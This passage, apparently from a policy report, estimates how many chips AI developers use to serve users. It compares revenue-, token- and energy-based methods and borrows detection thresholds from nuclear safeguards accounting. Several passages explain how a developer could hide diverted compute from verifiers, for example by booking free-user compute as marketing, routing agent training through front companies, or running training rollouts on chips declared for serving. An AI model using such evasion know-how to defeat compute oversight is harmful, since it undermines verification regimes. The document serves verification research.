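The third row is almost exactly right because another two errors nearly cancel. Counting cached tokens as if the chips had to read them afresh overstates the work, and using test speeds overstates how fast the chips do it. The errors would not cancel this closely for a service with a larger share of cached input. If 90% of the same input were cached, the live service would need fewer chips, but the estimate would still be 1,770.

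DeepSeek also published average speeds for its live service. Each server handling input processed 73,700 tokens a second, including cached tokens, and each server handling output generated 14,800 tokens a second. Those speeds imply 226.9 servers, almost exactly the published average. DeepSeek presumably calculated the speeds from the same token and server counts, so the match is not an independent check.

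The speeds imply that about 95 of DeepSeek's servers were reading input and 131 were writing output, so output took 58% of the chip time. At R1's prices, output brought in 65% of the revenue. The assumption that chip time is proportional to price was therefore fairly accurate for this service, even though prices were far above cost.

### Serving chips that do research at night

Demand for DeepSeek's models is high during the day and low at night. DeepSeek runs its service on all its servers at the busiest hours, then moves some to research and training when traffic falls. On the day covered by the published figures, the service used 278 servers at its peak. These held 2,224 chips, 410 more than the service used on average, so research and training could use about 9,840 chip-hours a day without taking capacity from users at the peak.

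If DeepSeek had declared all 2,224 chips as serving compute, an inspector visiting at the busiest hour would have found every chip serving users. Over the full day, however, 18% of the chips' time was available for other work. An outsider who perfectly estimated the average number of chips serving users would therefore find 410 fewer than declared. That gap would be the same whether the chips did other work at night or stood idle.

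DeepSeek could instead have declared an average of 1,814 serving chips and listed the remaining time as research. That declaration would have been accurate, and the reuse would not have counted as diversion.

DeepSeek's 410 chips are well below the thousands that Baker and colleagues want rules to cover, but a larger fleet with the same traffic pattern would reach that scale. OpenAI used about 500,000 H100-equivalents for serving in 2025. If its traffic rose and fell as DeepSeek's did, the capacity free outside peak hours would average about 113,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's users are probably spread over more time zones, which would reduce the swing in traffic.

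### How far one day generalises

The figures come from DeepSeek alone and cover a single day, so they don't show how traffic or chip numbers varied over the year. DeepSeek was also advertising its efficiency, which gave it a reason to report few chips, whereas a developer hiding diversion would want to report many. Still, 1,814 chips could plausibly have handled the traffic, because LMSYS's speed tests came within about 7% of DeepSeek's own measurements in the closest comparisons.

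Other developers may need more chips for the same traffic. Each layer of V3 and R1 has 256 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only eight of them for each token. To generate output, DeepSeek spread these experts over 144 chips, which works well only when enough requests arrive to keep every expert in use. A developer with less traffic would run smaller batches and need more chips per token.

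An estimate from tokens would probably also be less accurate for a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, because outsiders can't test its speed.

### Prices and disclosures since then

DeepSeek has since replaced V3 and R1 with its V4 series and changed its prices several times. According to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026), it made a 75% discount on V4 permanent in May 2026 and announced a peak-hour surcharge the following month. *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (TechNode, 2026) gives the starting date as August 17 and the peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time.

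DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page from September shows higher prices at all hours, with peak rates double the off-peak ones. The company then released V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model with 552 billion parameters. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that the model's cached input costs a fiftieth as much as fresh input off-peak. For R1, cached input cost about a quarter as much as fresh input.

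The table applies these later prices to the tokens from February 2025 and again assumes a 50% margin and $2 an hour.

| Price list | Revenue from the same tokens | Implied chips |
|---|---|---|
| R1, February 2025 | $562,000 | 5,850 |
| V4-Pro, before the August 2026 rise | $263,000 | 2,740 |
| V4-Pro, September 2026, off-peak | $516,000 | 5,370 |
| V4-Pro, September 2026, peak | $1,031,000 | 10,740 |
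| V4.1-Flash, September 2026, off-peak | $142,000 | 1,480 |

These models would not need the same number of chips as R1, so the table shows only how much the choice of price list changes the answer. The August price increase nearly doubled V4-Pro's off-peak revenue from this traffic, and therefore the implied number of chips.

DeepSeek's revenue grew by a similar factor. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that annualised revenue rose to $1 billion from less than $500 million a few months earlier, and attributes the growth to both higher prices and the models' continued popularity. An outsider who assumed a constant margin would conclude that DeepSeek's serving compute had more than doubled, even though much of the revenue increase may have come from prices alone.

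The fullest later figures for DeepSeek come from press reports of its accounts. *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* (张) gives gross margins for January to July 2026 of 82.9% on API sales and 44.6% for the company as a whole. Applying the API margin to the list-price revenue of February 2025 gives about 2,000 chips, which is 10% too many, while applying the company-wide margin gives 6,490. The API margin is the appropriate one because list-price revenue treats every token as a paid API token.

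A second report, 张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, adds that DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training and less than 30% for inference. Neither report gives the number of tokens or chips. Google publishes token counts but not the number of chips that process them, and Anthropic's prospectus gives compute costs but not token counts. DeepSeek's figures from February 2025 still appear to be the only ones from a major developer that cover tokens, prices and serving chips for the same day.

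## Use that brings in no revenue: free users and the developer's own work

DeepSeek's revenue was a poor guide to its chips, partly because its website and app were free. The same problem applies to OpenAI on a much larger scale. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and that roughly one in twelve of them pays. An outsider can learn almost nothing from subscription revenue about the computing that non-paying users consume, and so has to start from how many messages people send.

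### From messages to megawatts

The main study of ChatGPT's traffic is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI economists and academics from Harvard and Duke. It covers the service from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, from more than 700 million weekly users. TechSpot reports over 2.6 billion a day for June 2025, nearly six times the figure a year earlier. On either count, the average weekly user sent between three and four messages a day.

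The average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, according to Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025. Multiplying the two figures gives the average power:

> 2.5 billion messages × 0.34 watt-hours ÷ 24 hours ≈ 35 megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 35 megawatts runs about 25,000 H100s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the same power might run the equivalent of 40,000 H100s.

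Counting tokens instead gives an even lower estimate. If every message matched Epoch AI's short request, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, ChatGPT would have been writing 29 million tokens a second. The racks in Epoch AI's model would need about 4,900 chips to do that, or 12,000 H100-equivalents.

Sevilla and colleagues' cost figures, by contrast, imply that OpenAI used about 500,000 H100-equivalents to serve its users in 2025. Part of the difference arises because the study covers only consumer plans, as OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* points out, and so leaves out the API and business accounts. But this can't explain all of it, since free users alone seem to have cost OpenAI far more than 35 megawatts' worth of chips would.

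### What free users cost OpenAI

The Information reported that OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion serving paying users in 2025, out of more than $8 billion on all inference. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that the remaining $4 billion or so, 40% to 50% of the total, went on free users. At $2.00 an hour each, $4 billion would rent about 228,000 H100-equivalents for a year, nine times the energy calculation's result for free and paying consumers together.

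Dividing $4 billion a year by 2.5 billion messages a day gives 0.44 cents per message, enough to rent an H100 for nearly eight seconds. The 0.34 watt-hours per message that Altman gives would run the chip for less than one second. The true discrepancy is larger, because paying users sent some of those messages.

The suspicion that OpenAI books some of this compute as marketing comes from a discrepancy in The Information's reporting. The outlet reported that OpenAI spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, which it said was nearly double the amount for all of 2024. But it had earlier put the 2024 amount at $300 million. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the $2 billion includes the compute for free users, which they consider OpenAI's main form of advertising, and that the $300 million does not.

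If ordinary marketing grew in line with revenue, it cost less than $500 million in those six months. At least $1.5 billion would then have gone to compute for free users, enough to rent about 170,000 H100-equivalents for half a year. This is a guess, and OpenAI's audited accounts show a small marketing charge from Microsoft, which is some evidence against it.

Suppose the invented developer does use all 5,000 declared chips to serve outside users, and 2,250 of them handle free use. If it books the cost of those 2,250 chips as marketing, its gross margin is about 60% and the revenue calculation gives 2,750 chips. That is 2,250 fewer than the developer declared, even though its declaration is accurate.

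A verifier could ask the developer for the cost of free use and add it back, but the developer could inflate that cost to hide diverted chips. One per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 17,000 H100-equivalents, would cost $300 million a year to rent. Overstating a $4 billion free-user bill by 7% or 8% would hide it. Outsiders can use app downloads and surveys to estimate roughly how many people use ChatGPT, but not to check whether the average answer was 8% longer.

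### What an average text message leaves out

The ninefold discrepancy probably has several causes, and the energy figure is one of the weaker inputs. Mytton notes in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* that Altman didn't say whether a query is one exchange or a whole conversation, which model he meant, whether the average covers images and attached documents, or whether the energy includes cooling and networking. Altman's essay also appeared two months before GPT-5, so the figure can't reflect any changes that model brought.

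Google gave a better-defined number in August 2025, when it reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling. The active AI chips alone used 0.10 watt-hours, so the choice of what to include changes the figure by a factor of 2.4.

A median is also the wrong figure to multiply by the number of messages, because a few very long tasks can dominate total energy use without changing the median. TechSpot reports that agents can need up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard prompt. If one message in a hundred started a task of that size, and energy rose in proportion to tokens, the median would stay the same while total energy use rose elevenfold. Agents reuse a lot of cached input, so the real increase would be smaller, but it could still be several-fold.

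The table applies these points to ChatGPT. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in an interview, up from 1 billion two months earlier. The later rows use the 1.2 billion figure and assume, except where noted, that each user still sends as many messages as in mid-2025.

| Assumption | Messages a day | Average power | H100s at 1.4 kilowatts |
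|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours | 2.5 billion | 25 megawatts | 18,000 |
| Mid-2025, Altman's 0.34 watt-hours | 2.5 billion | 35 megawatts | 25,000 |
| November 2026, 0.34 watt-hours | 4.3 billion | 61 megawatts | 43,000 |
| November 2026, with 50% more messages per user | 6.4 billion | 91 megawatts | 65,000 |
| November 2026, with one message in a hundred starting a 1,000-fold agent task | 4.3 billion | 670 megawatts | 480,000 |

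The extra 50% comes from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. This is probably too high as an average for all users, since many are new. The last row shows that the number of messages matters much less than the computation that a small fraction of them trigger.

Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a relatively small share of consumer use, while practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. An average from such traffic is weak evidence about coding agents. OpenAI has since given paying users an always-on agent called Dots. Such an agent can presumably work for hours between messages, which a message count would not capture.

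Video is even further above the average in computing per request. OpenAI's Sora app, which made short videos from written descriptions, produced almost 7 million a day at its peak in November 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that 330 million videos cost OpenAI about $250 million, or 76 cents each. Their estimate uses the API price of $0.10 per second of video and assumes that OpenAI made a 20% profit on it. At that rate, the peak day cost $5.3 million. Renting the 25,000 chips in the text estimate costs $1.2 million a day, so Sora's videos may briefly have used over four times as much computing as 2.5 billion average messages.

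Still images probably fall in between. ChatGPT's users now generate 1.5 billion a week, according to ClawBeat, a news site that summarised the interview with Fry. That is about one image for every 20 messages, based on an estimated 4.3 billion messages a day. If an image took ten times as much energy as an average message, images would add about 50% to the energy used by messages.

Energy per message also leaves out the spare capacity needed for busy hours. Chips that are waiting for requests, or for data from memory, draw less than full power, so 35 megawatts can represent considerably more than 25,000 chips. The energy calculation therefore gives a minimum for the number of chips a developer needs, much like the calculation from token counts. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* makes the related point that agents and reasoning models raise demand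 beyond what the average query suggests.

### Search and advertising

Free use can bring in money without anyone paying for tokens. Google shows AI summaries in its search results and earns its money from advertisers. Epoch AI thinks these summaries probably make Google the largest producer of tokens today. A longer summary takes more compute but does not earn Google more, so dividing its advertising revenue by a price per token would not show how much compute it uses for inference.

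ChatGPT is moving the same way. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), Fry said ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, counting only questions that trigger a web search, but he gave no source for Google's volume. Such questions take more computing than their length suggests, because the model also reads the pages it finds. The article also reports that OpenAI said in October it would start showing pictures of sponsored products in ChatGPT, which had previously shown only names, logos and links.

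In January, Sevilla and colleagues thought that advertising could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue without any growth in users. An outsider who put those amounts through the revenue calculation, with a 30% margin and $2.00 per chip-hour, would infer 80,000 to 600,000 extra chips, even though the users and their messages hadn't changed. Advertising raises the margin, since the developer was already paying for the chips. An outsider who kept using the old margin would overestimate the serving compute, and the developer could divert chips without creating a gap between its declared compute and the estimate.

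### The developer's own staff

The developer's own use doesn't belong in the declaration, and it is harder to estimate than free use.

The best indication of the scale of a developer's internal use comes from Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, input and output combined, according to Epoch AI. That is about 700 million tokens per employee, or 23 million tokens a second in total, nearly a quarter of what OpenAI's API was processing in October 2025. Epoch AI's racks could handle this load with 500 chips for medium requests or 1,200 for long ones, equivalent to 1,300 to 3,000 H100s. Both figures are minimums, and the higher one already reaches the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues want rules to cover.

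Some of Meta's staff may have used other companies' models. Those tokens would be internal use for Meta but ordinary customer traffic for the company that ran the model. A verifier would therefore have to attribute tokens according to which chips processed them, rather than who employed the users.

Apple reportedly allows some of its software engineers $300 of tokens a day. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, compared with about 1 million a day for the average Meta employee. Apple's allowance is a maximum, though, and applies only to engineers.

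Staff use is harder to estimate at the AI developers themselves. Neither Google's API count nor Anthropic's prospectus gives a figure for it. The top user at OpenAI uses 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios. That is about 140 times the average at Meta. OpenAI had about 4,000 staff at the end of 2025. If they all used as much as Meta's average employee, a few dozen chips in Epoch AI's racks could serve them. If they all matched the top user, they would need between 3,400 and 8,100 chips, or up to 20,000 H100-equivalents. Headcount therefore doesn't show whether staff use is large enough to matter.

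A developer's internal use can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to research. TechSpot reports that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon scaled back efforts to encourage heavy internal use after costs rose. It also mentions a company that spent $500 million on Claude in a single month, largely because it had set no limits for its employees. That company received a bill, but when a developer's own staff use its models this heavily, the only sign may be that fewer chips are free.

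### Tests, synthetic data and practice attempts

Staff use of coding tools is probably a small part of internal inference. The two leaks about OpenAI's Azure spending suggest that it booked at least $2 billion of inference as research in 2025, if both documents are accurate and cover the same charges. That would pay for about 114,000 H100-equivalents for a year, nearly six times the highest estimate for staff use. The obvious candidates for the rest are testing, generating synthetic data and the practice attempts that agents make during training.

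Testing tends to come in bursts before a release, when a developer runs the new model through thousands of tasks and tries to provoke dangerous behaviour. A government that wanted to slow down AI development would presumably still want this work to continue. But when a developer tests whether a model can do AI research, the developer also learns how to make it better at AI research. The chips do the same computation whether people use the results to check the model's safety or to improve its abilities.

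Inference and training overlap most in the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, a training method. Generating a token takes about two operations for every active weight. Learning from that token takes about six: two to run the text through the model again and four to work out how to change the weights. Counting operations alone, generation is about a quarter of the work.

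It takes a larger share of the chips' time, because memory slows down generation. Suppose the chips reach 10% of their rated speed when generating and 40% when learning:

> share of chip time spent generating = (2 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.10 + 6 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 57%

If the developer discards half of the attempts because the model would learn nothing from them, inference's share of the chip time rises to 73%. The two speeds are guesses, but they make it plausible that most of the chip time in training an agent is inference, even without counting the time agents spend waiting for a program to run or a web page to load.

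The chips that generate attempts don't have to be near the ones that adjust the weights. They need an updated copy of the model from time to time, and they send back text and scores. At half a byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about seven minutes. A developer could therefore declare a small training cluster truthfully and generate the attempts on chips it had declared as serving customers. If the invented developer diverted 1,000 chips this way, each generating 1,000 tokens per second, it could produce 864,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens every day.

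Internal use is the hardest category for the commercial check. The diverted chips run the same software as the chips next to them, often with nearly the same model, and no customer can confirm or deny the work. Outsiders can survey free users or count app downloads, but they have no similar way to measure a program that sends requests to a model all night. If the verifier is looking for undeclared agent development, a legitimate allowance for "internal use" is where a developer would most naturally hide it.

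### Whether a developer could meter its own use

The opposing view is that none of this use has to stay hidden. A developer already counts every paying customer's tokens to bill them, and it could give each internal team an account, record the same information and declare the totals. Meta must have had such a system to arrive at 60 trillion tokens, and Apple needs one to enforce a daily limit. Companies do this to control costs, without any treaty requiring it.

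For ordinary staff use, this seems right. Suppose outside users account for all of the invented developer's 3.5 million tokens a second, which take up 3,500 of its 5,000 declared chips. If internal meters show another 600,000 tokens a second running on 600 chips, the developer should move those 600 out of its serving declaration, and the gap falls from 1,500 chips to 900. Spare capacity for busy hours could explain the remaining 900, so a verifier would have a much narrower question to settle.

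Agent training is harder to meter because the model's practice attempts needn't pass through the system that serves customers. Researchers can load the weights directly onto a group of chips and run the model with separate software that creates no account or bill. To meter all use, the developer would have to route every run of a model through a counter or fit counters to the chips. It would also have to report cached input, uncached input and output tokens separately for each model, because a total token count alone gives a poor estimate of the chips used.

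The developer and the verifier would also need to agree on how to label internal use. An engineer might use the same coding agent to fix the payment page and to improve the next model's training code. Labelling every request by purpose would be slow and error-prone. Labelling by team is simpler, but it would put both tasks under one heading. A rule could avoid the problem by capping all internal use regardless of purpose, but that would also restrict safety tests.

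A dishonest developer could still disguise its own agents as customers. It might open accounts through a subsidiary, or fund a friendly start-up that buys tokens and does the research on its behalf. The second arrangement would pass the commercial check because it would produce real invoices and payments. Even with a correct token count, a verifier would miss the disguise unless it knew who was behind the account.

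Metering would probably help most with honest developers, whose internal use currently widens the gap innocently. How much it helps with a dishonest developer depends on whether someone outside the company can confirm that no chips bypass the meter. At the least, a developer that hid its agents could no longer blame sloppy bookkeeping, because it would have to falsify particular accounts instead of leaving a vague total unexplained.

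## How large a gap would have to be to count as evidence

Better metering would narrow the gap, but every outside estimate contains errors, so some gap would remain even if the developer were honest. Before a verifier treats a gap as a sign of diversion, it has to know how large a gap those errors alone could produce. That depends partly on how well outsiders know the size of the developer's whole fleet.

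### How many chips the developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total number of chips, owned or rented, that each of five developers was using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The table is in millions of H100-equivalents, and the last column is added here.

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
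| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 0.94 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 1.54 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 0.88 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 1.03 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.15 |

OpenAI's figure is calculated from the power capacity of its data centres, which the company disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much arithmetic. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100s or enough GB200s to match 1,210 H100s, and OpenAI's mix works out at about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

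It's unclear what OpenAI's 1.9-gigawatt figure covers. Epoch AI puts a 10% chance on it including cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips. OpenAI also seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, which alone could put the chip count off by up to 45,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI also estimates the number of chips from spending, by dividing the rate of OpenAI's cloud spending at the end of each year by the price of a chip-hour. This gives 1.64 million chips for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, against 384,000 from power. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI was hiding chips, yet two reasonable methods gave estimates for 2024 that differed by 122,000.

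The evidence for the other developers is mostly weaker. Anthropic's estimate starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year or cheaper chips might explain the difference. For DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents, that 69% were running, and that DeepMind used 46% of those. The 46% is largely a guess, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

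SpaceXAI has by far the narrowest interval, because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis and its parent company has published chip counts for those sites.

### Matching the dates

OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, so an estimate of its serving compute means little without a fleet estimate for the same date. The table below matches the estimates from earlier sections by date, assuming that each fleet grew at a steady percentage rate (the first row also allows for straight-line growth).

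| Developer | Method | Date | Implied serving compute | Fleet | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Serving cost of $8.8 billion at $2.00 an hour | Average for 2025 | 502,000 | 900,000 to 1.06 million | 47% to 56% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages and energy per message | Mid-2025 | 25,000 to 40,000 | 820,000 | 3% to 5% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages converted to tokens | Mid-2025 | 12,000 | 820,000 | 1.5% |
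| OpenAI | API tokens | October 2025 | 5,000 to 13,000 | 1.3 million | 0.4% to 1% |
| Google | DeepMind's fleet minus its research | End of 2025 | 210,000 to 580,000 | 1.58 million | 13% to 37% |
| Google | Tokens from all products | October 2025 | 24,000 to 66,000 | 1.2 million | 2% to 6% |

Google doesn't publish what it spends on serving, so its money-based row is calculated by subtracting DeepMind's estimated research or training compute from Google's total. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's research spending that DeepMind used very roughly a million H100-equivalents for research. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at 40% of all Google's compute, which would be about 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

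Comparing figures from different dates can badly distort the shares. The highest message-based estimate for ChatGPT assumes that one message in a hundred starts a long agent task, and comes to 480,000 H100s in November 2026. That is 28% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI expects the fleet to more than triple during 2026, so the true share is closer to 10%.

### Why the estimates clash

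For OpenAI, the money-based estimate of inference compute is more than ten times the message-based ones. An outsider who trusted the message-based estimates and treated the money-based one as OpenAI's declared figure would conclude that OpenAI had diverted nearly half its fleet.

There are good reasons not to count this gap as evidence. The estimates from tokens also fall short for Google and for the industry as a whole, as they would if the method were wrong. Correcting for a larger model and for peak demand, as in the section on token counts, multiplies the estimates by 7.5. Both corrections are guesses, but together they raise Google's October estimate to between 180,000 and 500,000, which overlaps almost entirely with the figure from subtraction and so closes the gap.

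The same corrections leave a shortfall for OpenAI. Serving its ChatGPT messages and API tokens would take 17,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents, or 130,000 to 190,000 after correction. The money-based estimate is about three to four times the corrected figure, but the message and token counts leave out business accounts, images, video and long agent tasks. For DeepSeek, whose model was public and whose speed outsiders had measured, an estimate from tokens came within 36% of the real number of chips.

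The money-based share is also unconfirmed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, which agrees with the first row of the table. But both figures depend on how OpenAI divided its spending, so they would agree even if it had booked hidden work as serving.

### The detection threshold

Inspectors of nuclear plants have to decide how much missing plutonium should raise an alarm, and their method applies directly here. If the outsider's error follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with standard deviation σ, an alarm set at a gap of 1.645σ will give a false alarm for an honest developer only 5% of the time.

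Now consider a developer that has diverted an amount D. Its gap varies around D instead of zero. For the gap to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, D has to be another 1.645σ above it:

> detectable diversion = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

*Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) derives the same rule, rounded to 3.3. A diversion half that size has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm.

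A 90% interval for a normal error runs from 1.645σ below the middle to 1.645σ above it, so its full width is also 3.29σ. The last column of the fleet table is therefore the detection threshold for each developer's whole fleet. OpenAI could omit about 0.94 million H100-equivalents from its declared total before an outsider with Epoch AI's estimate had a 95% chance of noticing. DeepMind's threshold is almost as large as its fleet. These thresholds are approximate because the intervals are partly judgement and some are lopsided.

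If OpenAI declared that half its fleet served customers, and the outsider knew that share exactly, the threshold for the serving half would be 0.47 million. In practice the outsider has to estimate the share from costs, prices or traffic.

The rule also assumes that an honest developer's gap is zero on average. Spare capacity for busy hours makes that gap positive, so the verifier first has to subtract a reasonable allowance for the spare capacity. An error in that allowance shifts every later comparison in the same direction.

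### Adding up the errors

When an estimate comes from multiplying and dividing several quantities, and their errors are independent and fairly small, the relative errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

> (error in chips)² ≈ (error in serving cost)² + (error in chip-hour price)²

Sevilla and colleagues' 90% interval for OpenAI's gross margin implies that serving cost between 55% and 75% of revenue, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9% of the cost. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's price per H100-equivalent hour in 2024 was $1.50 to $2.50, a standard deviation of about 16%. If OpenAI's price is equally uncertain, the combined standard deviation is 18%.

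An 18% error on 502,000 chips is about 90,000 chips, so the threshold is about 300,000. That figure excludes uncertainty from the dispute over which of OpenAI's inference costs paid for research. The two leaks about its Azure spending differ by at least $2 billion, or 23% of the serving cost. Adding a guessed 20% error for this dispute raises the threshold to about 440,000 chips.

The token-based estimate is much less accurate than the money-based one. Its errors are factors, so they combine on a logarithmic scale. If the ranges from the earlier sections are 90% intervals, spanning a factor of 3 for request length, 3.75 for model size and 2 for peak demand, the combined 90% interval has a top 6.4 times its bottom. A developer that really needed 100,000 chips could declare up to 640,000 before an outsider had a 95% chance of objecting. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by accuracy, would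 only reduce the money-based estimate's 18% error to about 17%.

### What fits below the threshold

Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3 405B, in one of the largest known training runs of 2024. Its largest disclosed run of 2025, for a model it never released, used 32,000. Nine runs of that size would together use fewer H100s than the money-based threshold of 300,000, and 29 would use fewer than the threshold for OpenAI's whole fleet. Newer runs are probably larger, but three clusters the size of the one Meta built in late 2024, which had 100,000 H100s, would only just reach 300,000.

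In February 2025, DeepSeek's chips each generated about 1,070 tokens a second, with each user receiving 20 to 22 tokens a second. At those rates, 300,000 H100s could run 15 million agents at once. A larger model might need ten times as many chips per agent, which would reduce the number to 1.5 million.

Diverting 32,000 chips would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 10%. An outsider would have to know OpenAI's serving compute to within 0.3% to reliably detect a diversion of 5,000 chips, which is in line with the thousands that Baker and colleagues want rules to cover. The money-based estimate has a margin of error about 60 times as large.

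Even an alarm for a large diversion isn't proof. An alarm is 19 times as likely if a developer has diverted the threshold amount as if it is honest. If a verifier initially put the chance of such a diversion at 1%, an alarm would raise it to 16%. Checking five honest developers every quarter would produce about one false alarm a year, unless the same error affected every check. A verifier could set the alarm higher, but then a developer could divert more before setting it off.

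### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of accounting for decades, with far better measurements. A plant's operator starts with the material it had at the beginning of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is there at the end. Inspectors call any shortfall "material unaccounted for". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

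At a large plant, measurements accurate to 1% aren't good enough to detect the loss of a single bomb's worth of plutonium. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a detection threshold of 246 kilograms a year, more than 30 bombs' worth, for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of used fuel annually. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the IAEA acknowledged it couldn't detect the loss of one bomb's worth with 90% to 95% probability, and adopted a looser goal that it could meet with its instruments.

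Two Japanese plants at Tokai had large shortfalls. At one, a factory making plutonium fuel, powder stuck to the inside of the sealed cabinets where workers handled it. By 1994 the shortfall had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator's instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. It asked the operator to cut the cabinets open, and the operator refused until an American advocacy group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up cost $100 million. Kuperman and colleagues note that when the clean-up ended in November 1996, the remaining shortfall was below 10 kilograms but not below 8.

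The other case, at Tokai's reprocessing plant, is closer to the commercial check because it compared a calculated quantity with a measured one. Power stations had used computer models to calculate how much plutonium their used fuel contained, and the plant measured how much arrived. By 2002 the difference had grown to 206 kilograms. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report from Japan's science ministry, accounts for 147 of them:

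| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Liquid waste that bypassed the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay during storage | 29 kg |
| Residue on the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The last 59 kilograms, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, would have been enough for seven bombs. The ministry judged this amount to be consistent with errors in measurement and calculation and said there was no fear that anyone had removed plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The IAEA had reached the same view in January, as UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports. By 1998, the agency's own samples of the waste did not match the operator's figures, so the correction took about five years. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known the individual amounts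 so precisely.

Nuclear material accounting has detected a real loss, though not a diversion. At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety detectors had failed, and the first warning was an anomaly in the plutonium accounts, eight months after the leak began.

These precedents probably make the commercial check look more reliable than it is. Inspectors at nuclear plants can take their own samples, and they also have seals and cameras. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, so an operator can eventually open the cabinets and find it. The only trace of an idle chip-hour is whatever the operator recorded at the time.

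### Pizzas and flour

Tax auditors face a similar problem when they suspect a business of hiding sales. *Pizza Restaurant*, an audit guide from the United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS), shows how to estimate a restaurant's sales from its ingredients. The auditor gets invoices from the suppliers, then buys a large and a small pizza and has a laboratory weigh the flour, cheese and sauce in each. In the guide's example, the restaurant bought enough flour for 20,210 pizzas, enough cheese for 20,571 and enough sauce for 21,000. The auditor multiplies the lowest number by the average menu price of $6 to estimate sales of $121,260.

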